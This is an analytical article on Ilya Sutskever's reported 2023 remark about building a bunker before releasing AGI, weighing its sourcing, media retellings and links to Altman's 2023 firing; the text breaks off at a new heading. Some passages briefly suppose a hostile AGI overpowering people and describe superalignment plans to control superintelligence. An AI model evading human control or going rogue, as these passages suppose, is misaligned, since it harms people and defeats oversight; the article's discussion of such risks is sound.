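# Ilya Sutskever's reported remark that OpenAI would "build a bunker before we release AGI"

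## What Sutskever is reported to have said, and on whose word

On 15 May 2025, the journalist Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told colleagues the company, which makes ChatGPT, would build a bunker. By her account, he said this at a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Hao adapted the article ("the excerpt" from here on) from her book *Empire of AI*, which went on sale on 20 May. The remark first appeared in the excerpt, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the passage at length.

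Hao writes that Sutskever was laying out a plan to the newcomers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of the researchers interrupted to ask about the word "bunker". Sutskever answered: "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Hao then explains that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, and that the core scientists behind it would need protection. Sutskever added that, of course, "it's going to be optional whether you want to get into the ..."

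Sutskever was already famous in his field. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, write that he was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many experts treat as the start of the current AI era. Elon Musk recruited him to OpenAI three years later. A profile in Fortune (2023) credits him with a key role in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and another Fortune article (2023) notes that he sat on OpenAI's board. He had spent most of his working time making AI systems more capable, but by the summer of the meeting, according to Hao, he was spending half of it on safety.

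AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition cited in *AI will kill us/save us* (2025), Australian Book Review's review of Hao's book. Others use the term more loosely, and Al-Sibai calls it ill-defined in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. The Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* defines it more briefly as AI systems that are smarter than humans. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and it is a large part of what researchers mean by AI safety.

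According to the Fortune profile, Sutskever distinguished AGI from superintelligence, which he thought could arrive within ten years. The remark Hao attributes to him is about AGI, which OpenAI defines as a system able to do most paid work better than people can. Such a system would not necessarily be able to outwit everyone.

### One witness to the words

The dialogue comes from one unnamed researcher who, according to Hao, was present. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Hao writes "the researcher interrupted", which means the source is also the person who asked about the bunker. This helps the account in one respect, because someone who interrupted the chief scientist in front of other new colleagues has good reason to remember why.

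It also means that Sutskever's words reach the public through someone who found them odd at the time. The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", so the researcher had a settled view of him. Such a witness may be accurate, but will probably fill any gaps in memory with the more striking version.

The meeting took place in summer 2023 and the excerpt came out in May 2025, so the researcher could have been recalling the conversation up to nearly two years later. Hao cites no recording, transcript, message or notes for it. People usually remember the gist of a conversation much longer than its wording. They are more likely to remember a striking word like "bunker" than one like "definitely", and much of the remark's force comes from "definitely".

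Hao's other support is a single sentence saying that two other sources confirmed that Sutskever "commonly mentioned such a bunker". She does not place these two people at the meeting or quote what he said to them. Their accounts add little evidence that he spoke this particular sentence, but a lot of evidence that he talked about a bunker, arguably more than two extra people at the meeting would have. Everyone at one meeting can misread a joke in the same way, but it is harder to keep misreading something a colleague brings up repeatedly. Hao also writes that by the middle of 2023 he had begun to speak "more regularly about the idea of a bunker", which fits the two sources' accounts.

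None of this establishes whether Sutskever was serious. People often mention things they don't intend to do, and the line about the bunker being optional could be read as deadpan humour. Hao writes only that he "replied" and "added". Al-Sibai writes that he spoke "matter-of-factly", but nothing in Hao's passage supports that description.

The reason for the bunker is less well sourced than the remark about building one. Hao gives the reason in two sentences, outside quotation marks and without a source. They come between Sutskever's first reply and the words "he added", so readers will naturally take them as his reasoning. Hao very likely means them that way, but the wording is hers. The researcher may have relayed the reason from that meeting, or Hao may have put it together from several people who had heard Sutskever on the subject. The difference matters because the passage gives no other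 explanation of what the bunker was for.

Near this passage, Hao names Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, as one of her two sources for the statement that Sutskever by then believed AGI to be imminent. She does not cite him on the bunker.

The story comes from three anonymous sources, one of whom supplied the quotation. Their accounts make it very likely that Sutskever talked about a bunker more than once. He likely also used the exact sentence now attributed to him, but that is much less certain because the wording depends on one person's memory.

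### The reporting behind the excerpt

The credibility of anonymous testimony depends heavily on the reporter who gathered it, so Hao's methods matter here. She had covered OpenAI since 2019. According to Slashdot, her Atlantic article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, including executives. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that her book draws on correspondence, documents and 300 interviews with around 260 people, including about 40 from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. The online magazine Big Think also counts more than 260 interviewees.

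Those are large numbers for a book about one company, and they show that Hao had access, but they don't add witnesses to the bunker remark. The phrase "based on interviews with more than 90 employees" at the top of an article doesn't mean that 90 employees vouched for each scene in it.

OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, and Altman would not speak to Hao, as Hendrix pointed out when he interviewed her. Her account of 2023 therefore relies on people who chose to talk without the company's approval, and that group may well include a disproportionate number of disaffected people. Hendrix also described the book as full of Hao's interviews and interactions with OpenAI executives, including Sutskever, but Hao does not attribute any part of the bunker passage to Sutskever's own recollection.

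Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered when Fortune asked for comment. Hetzner and Ivanova add that they had asked outside normal working hours, and their article went up before eight in the morning, New York time, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the silence. The technology site Windows Central reports in *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* that Sutskever declined to comment. Declining would imply that he had at least seen the question, but the article gives no details of any exchange. Neither article includes a confirmation or a denial from him.

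Altman criticised the book as a whole on social media. In an interview with Hao, the news site Mashable asked why Altman had "tried to discredit" it. The interview, which also appears as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), is dated 19 May 2025, the day before the book was published, so Altman had criticised the book before the public could read it. The articles on the bunker in Fortune, Futurism and Windows Central quote no denial from him. Altman had an obvious interest in the book's reception, because it portrays him as not always truthful.

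A more substantial mark against the book came from its readers. One chapter deals with a data centre that Google proposed to build in Chile during a drought. When the book came out Hao told Hendrix that the centre would have used more than a thousand times the water that residents of the community typically consume. The writer Andy Masley and others checked the figures behind this comparison, and in November 2025 Hao acknowledged on X that the book's water-use figure was too high by a factor of about 1,000. She had made an error in converting units. (A factor of exactly 1,000 separates a cubic metre from a litre, which gives an idea of how easily such a slip happens and how much damage it does.)

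The mistake about litres should lower trust in the bunker story only slightly, because the two claims can go wrong in different ways. An author with immaculate notes can still take a number from a document and scale it wrongly. Reported speech goes wrong when a source misremembers or embellishes, or when a reporter believes the wrong person, and carelessness with units is only weak evidence that a reporter trusts sources too easily.

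The water error is still some evidence about the book's reliability. It got past whatever checking the book went through, although a comparison that extreme should have prompted someone to check it. It also supported the book's argument that AI companies behave like colonial empires, extracting resources and justifying themselves with talk of salvation. An author may question a figure less closely when it supports their argument, and a chief scientist's talk of a bunker supports the same one. Masley could find the water error because he could redo the calculation. Nobody outside Hao's circle of sources can check her account of the summer 2023 conversation that way, so the fact that no one has found an error in it is only mildly reassuring.

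In Hao's favour, she admitted the mistake publicly, and prize juries that could have known about it later honoured the book. The page for Hao's *Empire of AI* lists the National Book Critics Circle Award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for excellence in journalism, both received in 2026. Ronan Farrow, a reporter who later investigated Altman's dismissal, says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that she "has done great work on this". After Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI in a California court in spring 2026, Hao told an interviewer that it was good to see "lots of what I had discovered being laid out", in remarks reposted in Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026). Her view carries less weight because she was judging her own work. None of these endorsements is about the bunker remark. They make it less likely that Hao invented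 or exaggerated what her sources told her, but a source could still have done so.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Most people who know the remark first came across it outside The Atlantic. Fortune, Futurism, Windows Central, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the magazine VICE all ran versions, and the BBC later included it in *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping*, a feature about the shelters of the very rich. Several outlets altered the story. Each change is small, but most make it sound more certain or stranger than it does in Hao's text.

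| Retelling | What the retelling has | What Hao wrote in the excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner and Ivanova (Fortune) | Sutskever told "his team"; "people present" vouch for his words | He told a group of new researchers; one person present vouches for his words |
| Al-Sibai (Futurism) | The two confirming sources were there for the exchange; governments go unmentioned | The two sources say he commonly mentioned a bunker; governments' desire for AGI is the reason for it |
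| Windows Central | He spoke at a meeting of "key scientists" | He spoke to new researchers |
| NDTV | "Key scientists" again; the bunker guards against an end-of-the-world "rapture" | "Rapture" is the researcher's word for what Sutskever believed |
| VICE | A researcher asked whether he was serious, and he "doubled down" | The researcher asked only, "the bunker?" |
| BBC | He suggested digging an underground shelter for the company's top scientists | He spoke of building a bunker; nobody mentions digging |

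Al-Sibai's change distorts the evidence the most. She puts all three sources at the same meeting, which turns one witness to the dialogue into three and makes the quotation seem far better supported than it is. Hetzner and Ivanova's plural, "people present", has a similar effect.

The change of audience also affects how the remark reads. A chief scientist who tells "key scientists" about a bunker sounds like he is briefing the people who would have to carry out the decision. With new researchers who had barely arrived, a senior figure might talk expansively to impress on them how serious the work was, or simply to see how they reacted.

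Headlines presented the remark as a plan. In Fortune's, Sutskever "planned for a doomsday bunker", and in Windows Central's, OpenAI scientists, in the plural, wanted one. The word "doomsday" does not appear in the exchange. "Planned" has some basis, because Hao introduces the scene by writing that Sutskever "laid out a plan". She may mean a plan for the arrival of AGI that included the bunker, or she may mean the bunker itself. Either way, the passage contains no site, budget or builder, and no sign that anyone at OpenAI had taken a first step towards building it.

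The BBC feature is the most careful of these versions, despite its reference to digging. It says Sutskever is "widely reported to have said" the sentence, and adds that whom he meant by "we" is unclear. He could have meant OpenAI, in which case a board member was announcing company policy to new staff, or the smaller circle of researchers around him, who had no power to commit the company. In the exchange, the "we" who would release AGI must be the company, while the "we all" who would get into the bunker appears to include the people he was talking to, since he told them that going in would be optional. But Hao's explanatory sentences narrow the shelter to the core scientists, and researchers who had only just joined would hardly have counted among them.

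## What the bunker was for, and whether the belief behind it was sound

A bunker might protect AI researchers from people who want their technology, from disorder after its release, or from the AGI itself. Hao's brief explanation mentions only governments that want the technology. Fortune presents that explanation as Sutskever's own reasoning, though the wording is Hao's.

### What a shelter could keep out

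A government that wanted AGI might kidnap the scientists to make them work for it, or kill them to keep the technology from a rival. Guards and thick walls help against kidnappers and assassins, but they would help much less against the US government, which could get a court order or cut off the electricity. Putting the key people in one place also makes them easier for an attacker to find.

The AI model might be more valuable to a thief than the scientists. A model is a very large file of numbers (the "weights"), and a thief who copied the file could run the model without help from the people who built it. A thief would still want people who could improve the model, but if the scientists were in the bunker and the weights were on servers elsewhere, the more valuable target would be outside. The reason Hao gives does explain why OpenAI might want a shelter, but a shelter would deal with only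 part of the problem. The word "optional" is also a little odd here, because an employer worried about secrets would want every scientist inside, whereas one worried about the staff's safety could let them choose.

Nobody in the exchange mentions riots, economic collapse or war. The closest support for the idea that the bunker was meant for disorder is Hao's remark, which Slashdot also quotes, that Sutskever seemed consumed by thoughts of a "civilizational transformation". "Once we all get into the bunker" does sound like people waiting for trouble to pass, and a stocked shelter would help if the trouble lasted weeks. It would help much less if AGI permanently removed most paid work, because nobody could wait that out. The shelter's guards could also be a danger to its owner. A former bodyguard of a billionaire with a bunker once told the BBC feature's writer, apparently seriously, that the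 security team's first priority in a real catastrophe would be to eliminate the boss and take the bunker themselves.

Many readers have assumed that the danger was a hostile AGI, although the reported remark contains nothing about one. A shelter makes the least sense against that danger. A system able to overpower governments and armies would have little trouble with a few dozen people underground who need air, food and power. A weaker system might fail to get in, but it would probably fail against everyone else too, and then the scientists wouldn't need the bunker.

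Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, similarly wrote in *AI #117*, published a week after the excerpt, that a bunker "will do you absolutely no good against the AGI itself". He still thought it better to know you need a plan than not to, and he allowed that a bunker might help against some other threats "in a brief early window". A reader replied in the comments that Sutskever understood this very clearly and had been "quite explicit" that the bunker was only for the turmoil of the "transition period", and quoted the passage from the excerpt as proof.

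The reader is probably right that Sutskever didn't expect concrete to stop an AGI, but "explicit" is too strong. The sentences about governments are Hao's, and they don't mention a transition period or turmoil in general. The reader and Mowshowitz also disagree less than it seems, since Mowshowitz had already granted that a bunker could be useful early on. They differ on whether Sutskever knew its limits, and his reported words don't show whether he did.

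The premise that governments would take an intense interest in the technology has held up well. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in "The AI arms race has a new front". Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, now want AI labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. None of this shows that scientists needed physical shelter, since governments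 can pursue a technology they badly want through diplomacy, regulation or computer espionage without abducting its inventors.

### Plan, joke or figure of speech

The best evidence that Sutskever really intended to build a bunker is the word "definitely", together with the report that he commonly mentioned one. His phrase "Once we all get into the bunker" also suggests a real intention, because it treats the bunker as settled and moves on to what happens next, as people do when they have already thought something through. But people also talk this way about a running joke, and a joke would explain the repetition as well as a plan would.

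"Optional" can support either reading. VICE takes it as an attempt to play down how "bonkers" he had sounded, which would make the first reply serious and the second embarrassed. But it is also funny for a chief scientist to assure new staff that nobody has to use the doomsday shelter, and he may well have known that. Only his tone could settle this, and nobody has described it reliably.

Hao mentions no site, budget or design in the passage, which is decent evidence against a project already under way. If there had been one, someone among her more than 260 interviewees might have been expected to mention such details. The omission is weaker evidence against an intention, because Sutskever said the bunker would be built before OpenAI released AGI, and he left in 2024, before the company had released anything it called AGI.

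People often infer from inaction that someone doesn't believe what they say. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz discusses an exchange about this inference. James Rosen-Birch had argued that people who predict AI will replace most work don't believe it "in any meaningful way", since otherwise they would be pushing much harder for social safety nets. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that many of them are sincere but think that what happens afterwards isn't their job. Sutskever could likewise have meant the remark and done nothing about it. Piper's explanation fits him less well than it fits most people, though, because protecting OpenAI's scientists arguably was his job. He led the research and sat on the board, so he could have asked for money for a bunker.

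He may also have used "bunker" loosely for something more ordinary than a doomsday shelter, such as a guarded laboratory where the staff could live. The US government housed many of its atomic scientists behind fences at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Some of Mark Zuckerberg's neighbours in Palo Alto also use "bunker" loosely, for an underground space listed as basements on his building permits, according to the BBC.

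The evidence doesn't settle which of these he meant. Everything in the excerpt is consistent with a plain statement of intent, or with a half-serious remark from someone who really expected to need protection. It is also consistent with a joke, though that reading is a bit more strained.

### "Literally, a rapture"

The researcher who told Hao that Sutskever and others expected AGI to bring about a rapture added, "Literally, a rapture." Many American evangelicals believe that God will take the faithful up to heaven in the rapture, and in the best-known version everyone else stays behind to face a time of disaster. Nobody has reported that Sutskever expected this. The researcher probably used "literally" for emphasis and meant that some colleagues expected AGI to transform the world suddenly and completely.

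Hao doesn't report Sutskever using the word himself, and the researcher may have got the idea partly from the bunker remark. A small group going into a shelter before a great transformation sounds religious whether or not anyone means it that way. If so, the comment is an interpretation of that remark and adds little independent evidence about Sutskever's beliefs.

It also fits poorly with a shelter against governments. States have kidnapped and killed weapons scientists before, so fearing them requires no faith, and someone who expects to be among the saved has little need for a bunker. The two ideas are compatible if Sutskever expected a dangerous period followed by paradise. Hao writes that he seemed to people around him to be both "boomer and doomer", her terms for those who expect AGI to bring utopia and those who expect it to destroy humanity. But he is not reported to have said that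 he expected this sequence.

The word "rapture" spread further than the political explanation for the bunker. VICE makes Sutskever sound like someone "bracing for a Judgment Day". Windows Central writes of AGI's "potential to rapture humanity", using the word to mean an attack, though in Christian belief the rapture is a rescue.

### Faith or forecast

Hao has since made the religious comparison herself. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea" and describes a "quasi-religious notion" that an AI god will emerge and solve humanity's problems. She also points out that scientists don't agree on what intelligence is. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she argues that there is no scientific evidence that anyone can develop AGI, so people who are sure it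 is coming soon are relying on belief, and "they talk about it as a belief, too".

Her other reason is that believers can't tell her how AGI would lead to utopia or to ruin. One researcher told her, his eyes wide, that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it could help the middle class. When she pressed him, he suggested cash payouts, and she asked who would pay. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists, and the cost* (Bellan, 2025), she also recalls interviewing people "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs".

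Other writers have made the same comparison. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (eschatology is the theology of the end of the world), finds the excitement suspicious and notes that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory.

A shaking voice is very poor evidence about AGI, though it is good evidence about the speaker. Hao's questions to the optimist exposed a real gap in his account of who would get the money. He could still be right that machines will soon do most paid work, even if he had no idea how to feed the poor.

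The pessimists she describes to Democracy Now! come closer to giving an argument. They think human intelligence is a form of computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. Digital minds could then share what they learn perfectly, whereas people constantly misunderstand each other, so the machines would improve much faster. They add that no species has ever ruled over a superior one. Each step can be disputed, but none has to be taken on faith. Philosophers have disputed the first for decades, and the last moves rather quickly from animals to machines. Nate Soares, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, gives a different argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that the systems already do things nobody asked for. He also says developers have very little ability to make the systems care about good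 things, which becomes dangerous as the systems get smarter. Researchers can check at least the claims about present systems.

Hao also appeals to evidence. She told Scientific American about a survey in which roughly 75 per cent of long-standing AI researchers not paid by the industry didn't think the field was on the path to AGI. If expert judgement can count against AGI, the question is at least partly scientific, and believers can bring evidence too. Sutskever had evidence from watching neural networks gain abilities as they grew, from AlexNet to GPT-3. That gave him good reason to expect more progress, but it didn't show that AGI was imminent. The excerpt doesn't explain how he got from one belief to the other.

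### The BBC's sceptics, a year later

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the BBC that general intelligence is as absurd an idea as an "Artificial General Vehicle". He flew to Kenya in an Airbus, drives to the university and walks to the cafeteria, and no vehicle could do all three. He argues that the right kind of intelligence also depends on the task. This is a good argument against the idea of one mind that is best for every purpose, but a weaker one against OpenAI's definition, which requires only that a system beat people at most economically valuable work. Such a system could use different tools for different jobs, as Lawrence used a plane and a car. His argument would not have made the scientists any safer either, because a government might want a very useful machine even if calling it generally intelligent made no sense.

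Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, complained that AGI's promoters "move the goalposts all the time" and said AI was "nowhere near human intelligence". Babak Hodjat, chief technology officer of the IT company Cognizant, thought AGI would require several "fundamental breakthroughs". He said a language model retains a new fact only while someone keeps repeating it, and that such models "don't quite know what they know".

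Hall's "nowhere near" dates from October 2025 and is no longer a reasonable description. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026).

Everyday professional work has turned out to be harder for AI. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, which is close to what Hodjat meant about models not knowing what they know. Results from one organisation's tasks can't settle whether AI outperforms people at most paid work, but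 they are a good reason to doubt that it does yet. Sutskever was right to expect machines to become far more capable soon, but if he thought in the summer of 2023 that AGI was only a year or two away, he was too early.

### Marketing to whom?

Vince Lynch, chief executive of the AI company IV.AI, told the BBC that talk of AGI is "great marketing", because people want to give money to whoever is building the smartest thing that has ever existed. He added that AGI is "not a two-years-away thing", a prediction that can't be confirmed until October 2027. When asked whether AGI would ever arrive, he paused for a long time and said he didn't know.

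Hao also thinks the term AGI is useful to the companies because it has no fixed meaning. She told The Intercept (2026) that Altman describes AGI to consumers as an amazing digital assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer and poverty. She said OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines it as a system that can generate $100 billion in revenue. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also sees commercial logic behind the definition, but gives the figure as $100 billion in profits, a much higher bar.

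The bunker remark doesn't fit this pattern well, because it would have been almost useless as advertising. Sutskever made it at a meeting with new researchers, and the public heard nothing about it for almost two years. Hao mentions no investors, customers or politicians in the room.

However, the remark could also have served to motivate new staff. According to Hao on Democracy Now!, Altman gave OpenAI its mission partly to attract talent, because the company started late and couldn't match Google's money. In Masters of Scale's *How today’s AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she quotes a line he posted on his blog in 2013: "The most successful people build religions." A newcomer who is told that governments will come after the company's scientists is also being told that the work matters enormously, and may work harder for it. Sutskever could have had that in mind, but there is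 no direct evidence of it. The remark seems to have had the opposite effect on the only listener whose reaction is public.

A belief can be both sincere and useful to the person who holds it. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, told Clearer Thinking that many heads of AI companies wrote about these ideas long before they were billionaires. They can't have invented the ideas to protect their fortunes, although the money may have made the ideas easier to keep believing. Hao told Scientific American that she finds it really hard to tell whether Altman believes in AGI or just finds the belief politically useful. The case for sincerity is better with Sutskever, because he kept bringing up the bunker with colleagues, and he wasn't trying to sell them anything.

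## What the remark shows about OpenAI's leaders before Altman was fired

There is much evidence that Sutskever expected AGI soon and expected it to cause an upheaval, but not much that OpenAI's other leaders expected the same, or that the board fired Altman because of it. Many readers who now take the bunker remark as a clue to the firing usually assume all three claims, though each needs its own evidence. The board fired Altman in November 2023, a few months after Sutskever spoke to the new researchers. Al-Sibai mentions Hao's forthcoming book about the failed ouster in the same sentence in which she turns to Sutskever.

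The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November. Sutskever voted for it, along with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In their public statement, they accused Altman only of not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff's letter asking for Altman's return. Less than five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

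Because the directors said so little, other people explained the firing. Two days later, Hao and her colleague Charlie Warzel described it in The Atlantic as the climax of a struggle between those who wanted to commercialise AI quickly and those who feared it might destroy humanity. Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis, has insisted that effective altruists were behind it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) This explanation suited Altman, who had less need to answer a charge of dishonesty if the people making it were fanatics. It was already well established when the public heard about the bunker remark.

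### What Sutskever expected

Evidence apart from the bunker remark also suggests that Sutskever expected AGI soon. He had long thought it inevitable, according to the passage that Slashdot quotes. Hao writes that by summer 2023 he thought it was imminent, and Hinton let her cite him by name in support. Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so he may have been quick to assume that Sutskever, his former student, shared his worries. He is still a much better witness than an anonymous colleague. However, "imminent" is Hao's word, and she doesn't say when Sutskever expected AGI to arrive.

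On 5 July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Their post, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), announced a new research team to work on controlling such a system, which they admitted they had no way to do. Existing methods depend on people supervising the AI, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem, and the team aimed to solve it within four years.

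The two also said they were optimistic, and their plan explains how someone could be both frightened of superintelligence and eager for AGI. They wanted to build an AI about as good as a person at alignment research, run it on a vast scale, and use it to work out how to control more capable systems. Someone with that plan wants to have AGI early and keep it out of the wrong hands, not hide from it. That fits the reason Hao gives for the bunker.

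The announcement was also a job advertisement, and Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". But Sutskever talked the same way elsewhere. In October 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that the change would be "monumental, earth-shattering" and that it was obviously important that no superintelligence go rogue. A former employee also recalled Sutskever telling a company-wide meeting that nearly everyone there would have to switch to safety within a few years.

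So Sutskever expected AGI soon, and an upheaval. If Hao's explanation of the bunker reflects Sutskever's own thinking, he also feared what governments might do to the scientists, a fear missing from his public statements.

### How many others agreed

Two of the best-known stories about OpenAI in this period are also about Sutskever. Hao and Warzel reported that he led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. They also reported that at a 2023 offsite meeting for OpenAI's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy that he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an unaligned AI. Both stories are good evidence about Sutskever but much weaker evidence about the people who chanted or stood around the fire, since most people will join in at an office party, particularly when a co-founder is leading. OpenAI has since used the slogan on plaques and merchandise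 as an optimistic promise of abundance.

Altman had also warned about the dangers of AI. In January 2023 he said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". In May he told a Senate committee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Later that month he and Sutskever both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

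Altman had made preparations too, but mostly for other disasters. In 2016 he told the journalist Tad Friend that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land at Big Sur that he could fly to. Friend also reported that Altman's backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Friend describes this as a plan for a pandemic, though people often cite it as preparation for AGI. Altman did say that an attack by AI was among the catastrophes his friends discussed when drunk. In October 2023, weeks before the firing, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked Altman on stage about a bunker. He said he had "structures", but that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. Mowshowitz made the same objection to Sutskever's bunker a year and a half later.

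Around the time of OpenAI's founding, Altman had reportedly also raised the possibility that the US government would take over the company and move it to a secure bunker in the desert. Sutskever's bunker, by contrast, was supposed to protect the scientists from governments.

Hao's division between boomers and doomers suggests that OpenAI's leaders didn't all expect the same thing from AGI. Boomers generally want to build AGI faster, while doomers want to slow it down or keep it under tight control. Both camps think AGI is coming and will change nearly everything, so the leaders may well have agreed on that much. They disagreed about whether to be afraid of it, and people usually read the bunker remark as a sign of fear. Hao can't confidently place Altman in either camp because she is unsure whether he believes in AGI at all.

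How OpenAI used its computers is better evidence of its leaders' priorities than what they said on stage. OpenAI promised its superalignment team twenty per cent of the company's computing power, but four people who worked on the team or closely with it have said that it received between one and two per cent. OpenAI disputes this. If the four are right, the people who controlled the hardware either didn't share Sutskever's urgency or put products first despite sharing it.

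If every leader at OpenAI expected an upheaval, Altman did too, so that expectation can't by itself explain why the directors fired him. It would make the firing harder to explain, because the directors would have to have feared AGI more than he did or thought he was neglecting a danger they all recognised.

### Sutskever's case against Altman

The excerpt gives a more specific reason why Sutskever turned against Altman. By the middle of 2023, Hao writes, he was losing faith that OpenAI could reach AGI, or be trusted with it, while Altman led the company. He thought Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and ruining the chances of sound safety decisions. Someone who simply dreaded AGI would have welcomed the slower research. Shortly before the firing, he told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The allusion to nuclear weapons leaves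 little doubt that he had the stakes in mind. But he was judging Altman's fitness, and he could have reached the same judgement however soon he expected AGI.

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's turn from charity to business. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. The directors had asked him to collect the evidence, and most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

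Much of what the lawyers went through was office politics. Sutskever accused Altman of setting Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, and of retaliating against Murati for her feedback. He also said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. One section did concern safety. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a company lawyer's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Even there, his complaint was about the alleged lie, and when asked whether the model involved, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, he said he didn't know.

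The dates also count against one version of the apocalyptic explanation, that a sudden fright in 2023 turned Sutskever against Altman. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which means since autumn 2022 or earlier. Removing him wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Hao dates the more regular bunker talk to the middle of 2023, when Sutskever already wanted Altman out. The dates don't count against the explanation more broadly, because Sutskever had believed in AGI for much longer.

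He repeated the main points in court on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says he spent a year collecting evidence for the board. In the deposition, he had said that he considered the removal for a year and wrote a memo because directors asked for it. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he told the court that an environment in which executives lack correct information isn't "conducive to reach any grand goal". The word "any" makes the objection general enough that he could have raised it at a company trying to cure malaria. Reuters adds that he counted creating safe AGI among those goals.

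The word "bunker" doesn't appear in the 27 pages of Sutskever's deposition that are posted online, out of more than 350, or in the reports of his court testimony by Reuters and WIRED. Its absence is mildly informative, because OpenAI's lawyer had a motive to raise the subject. She asked whether Sutskever regarded Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety, and about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. She was evidently interested in the idea that ideology had influenced the board, and a chief scientist's plans for a bunker would have been useful to her. She may have asked about them in the pages that aren't posted.

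At the time of the trial, Sutskever owned about $7 billion worth of OpenAI, and he had said in his deposition that the company was probably paying his lawyers. These interests gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, and perhaps to leave out anything that made its founders look eccentric, but they gave him no reason to repeat under oath that its chief executive had lied.

### The other directors

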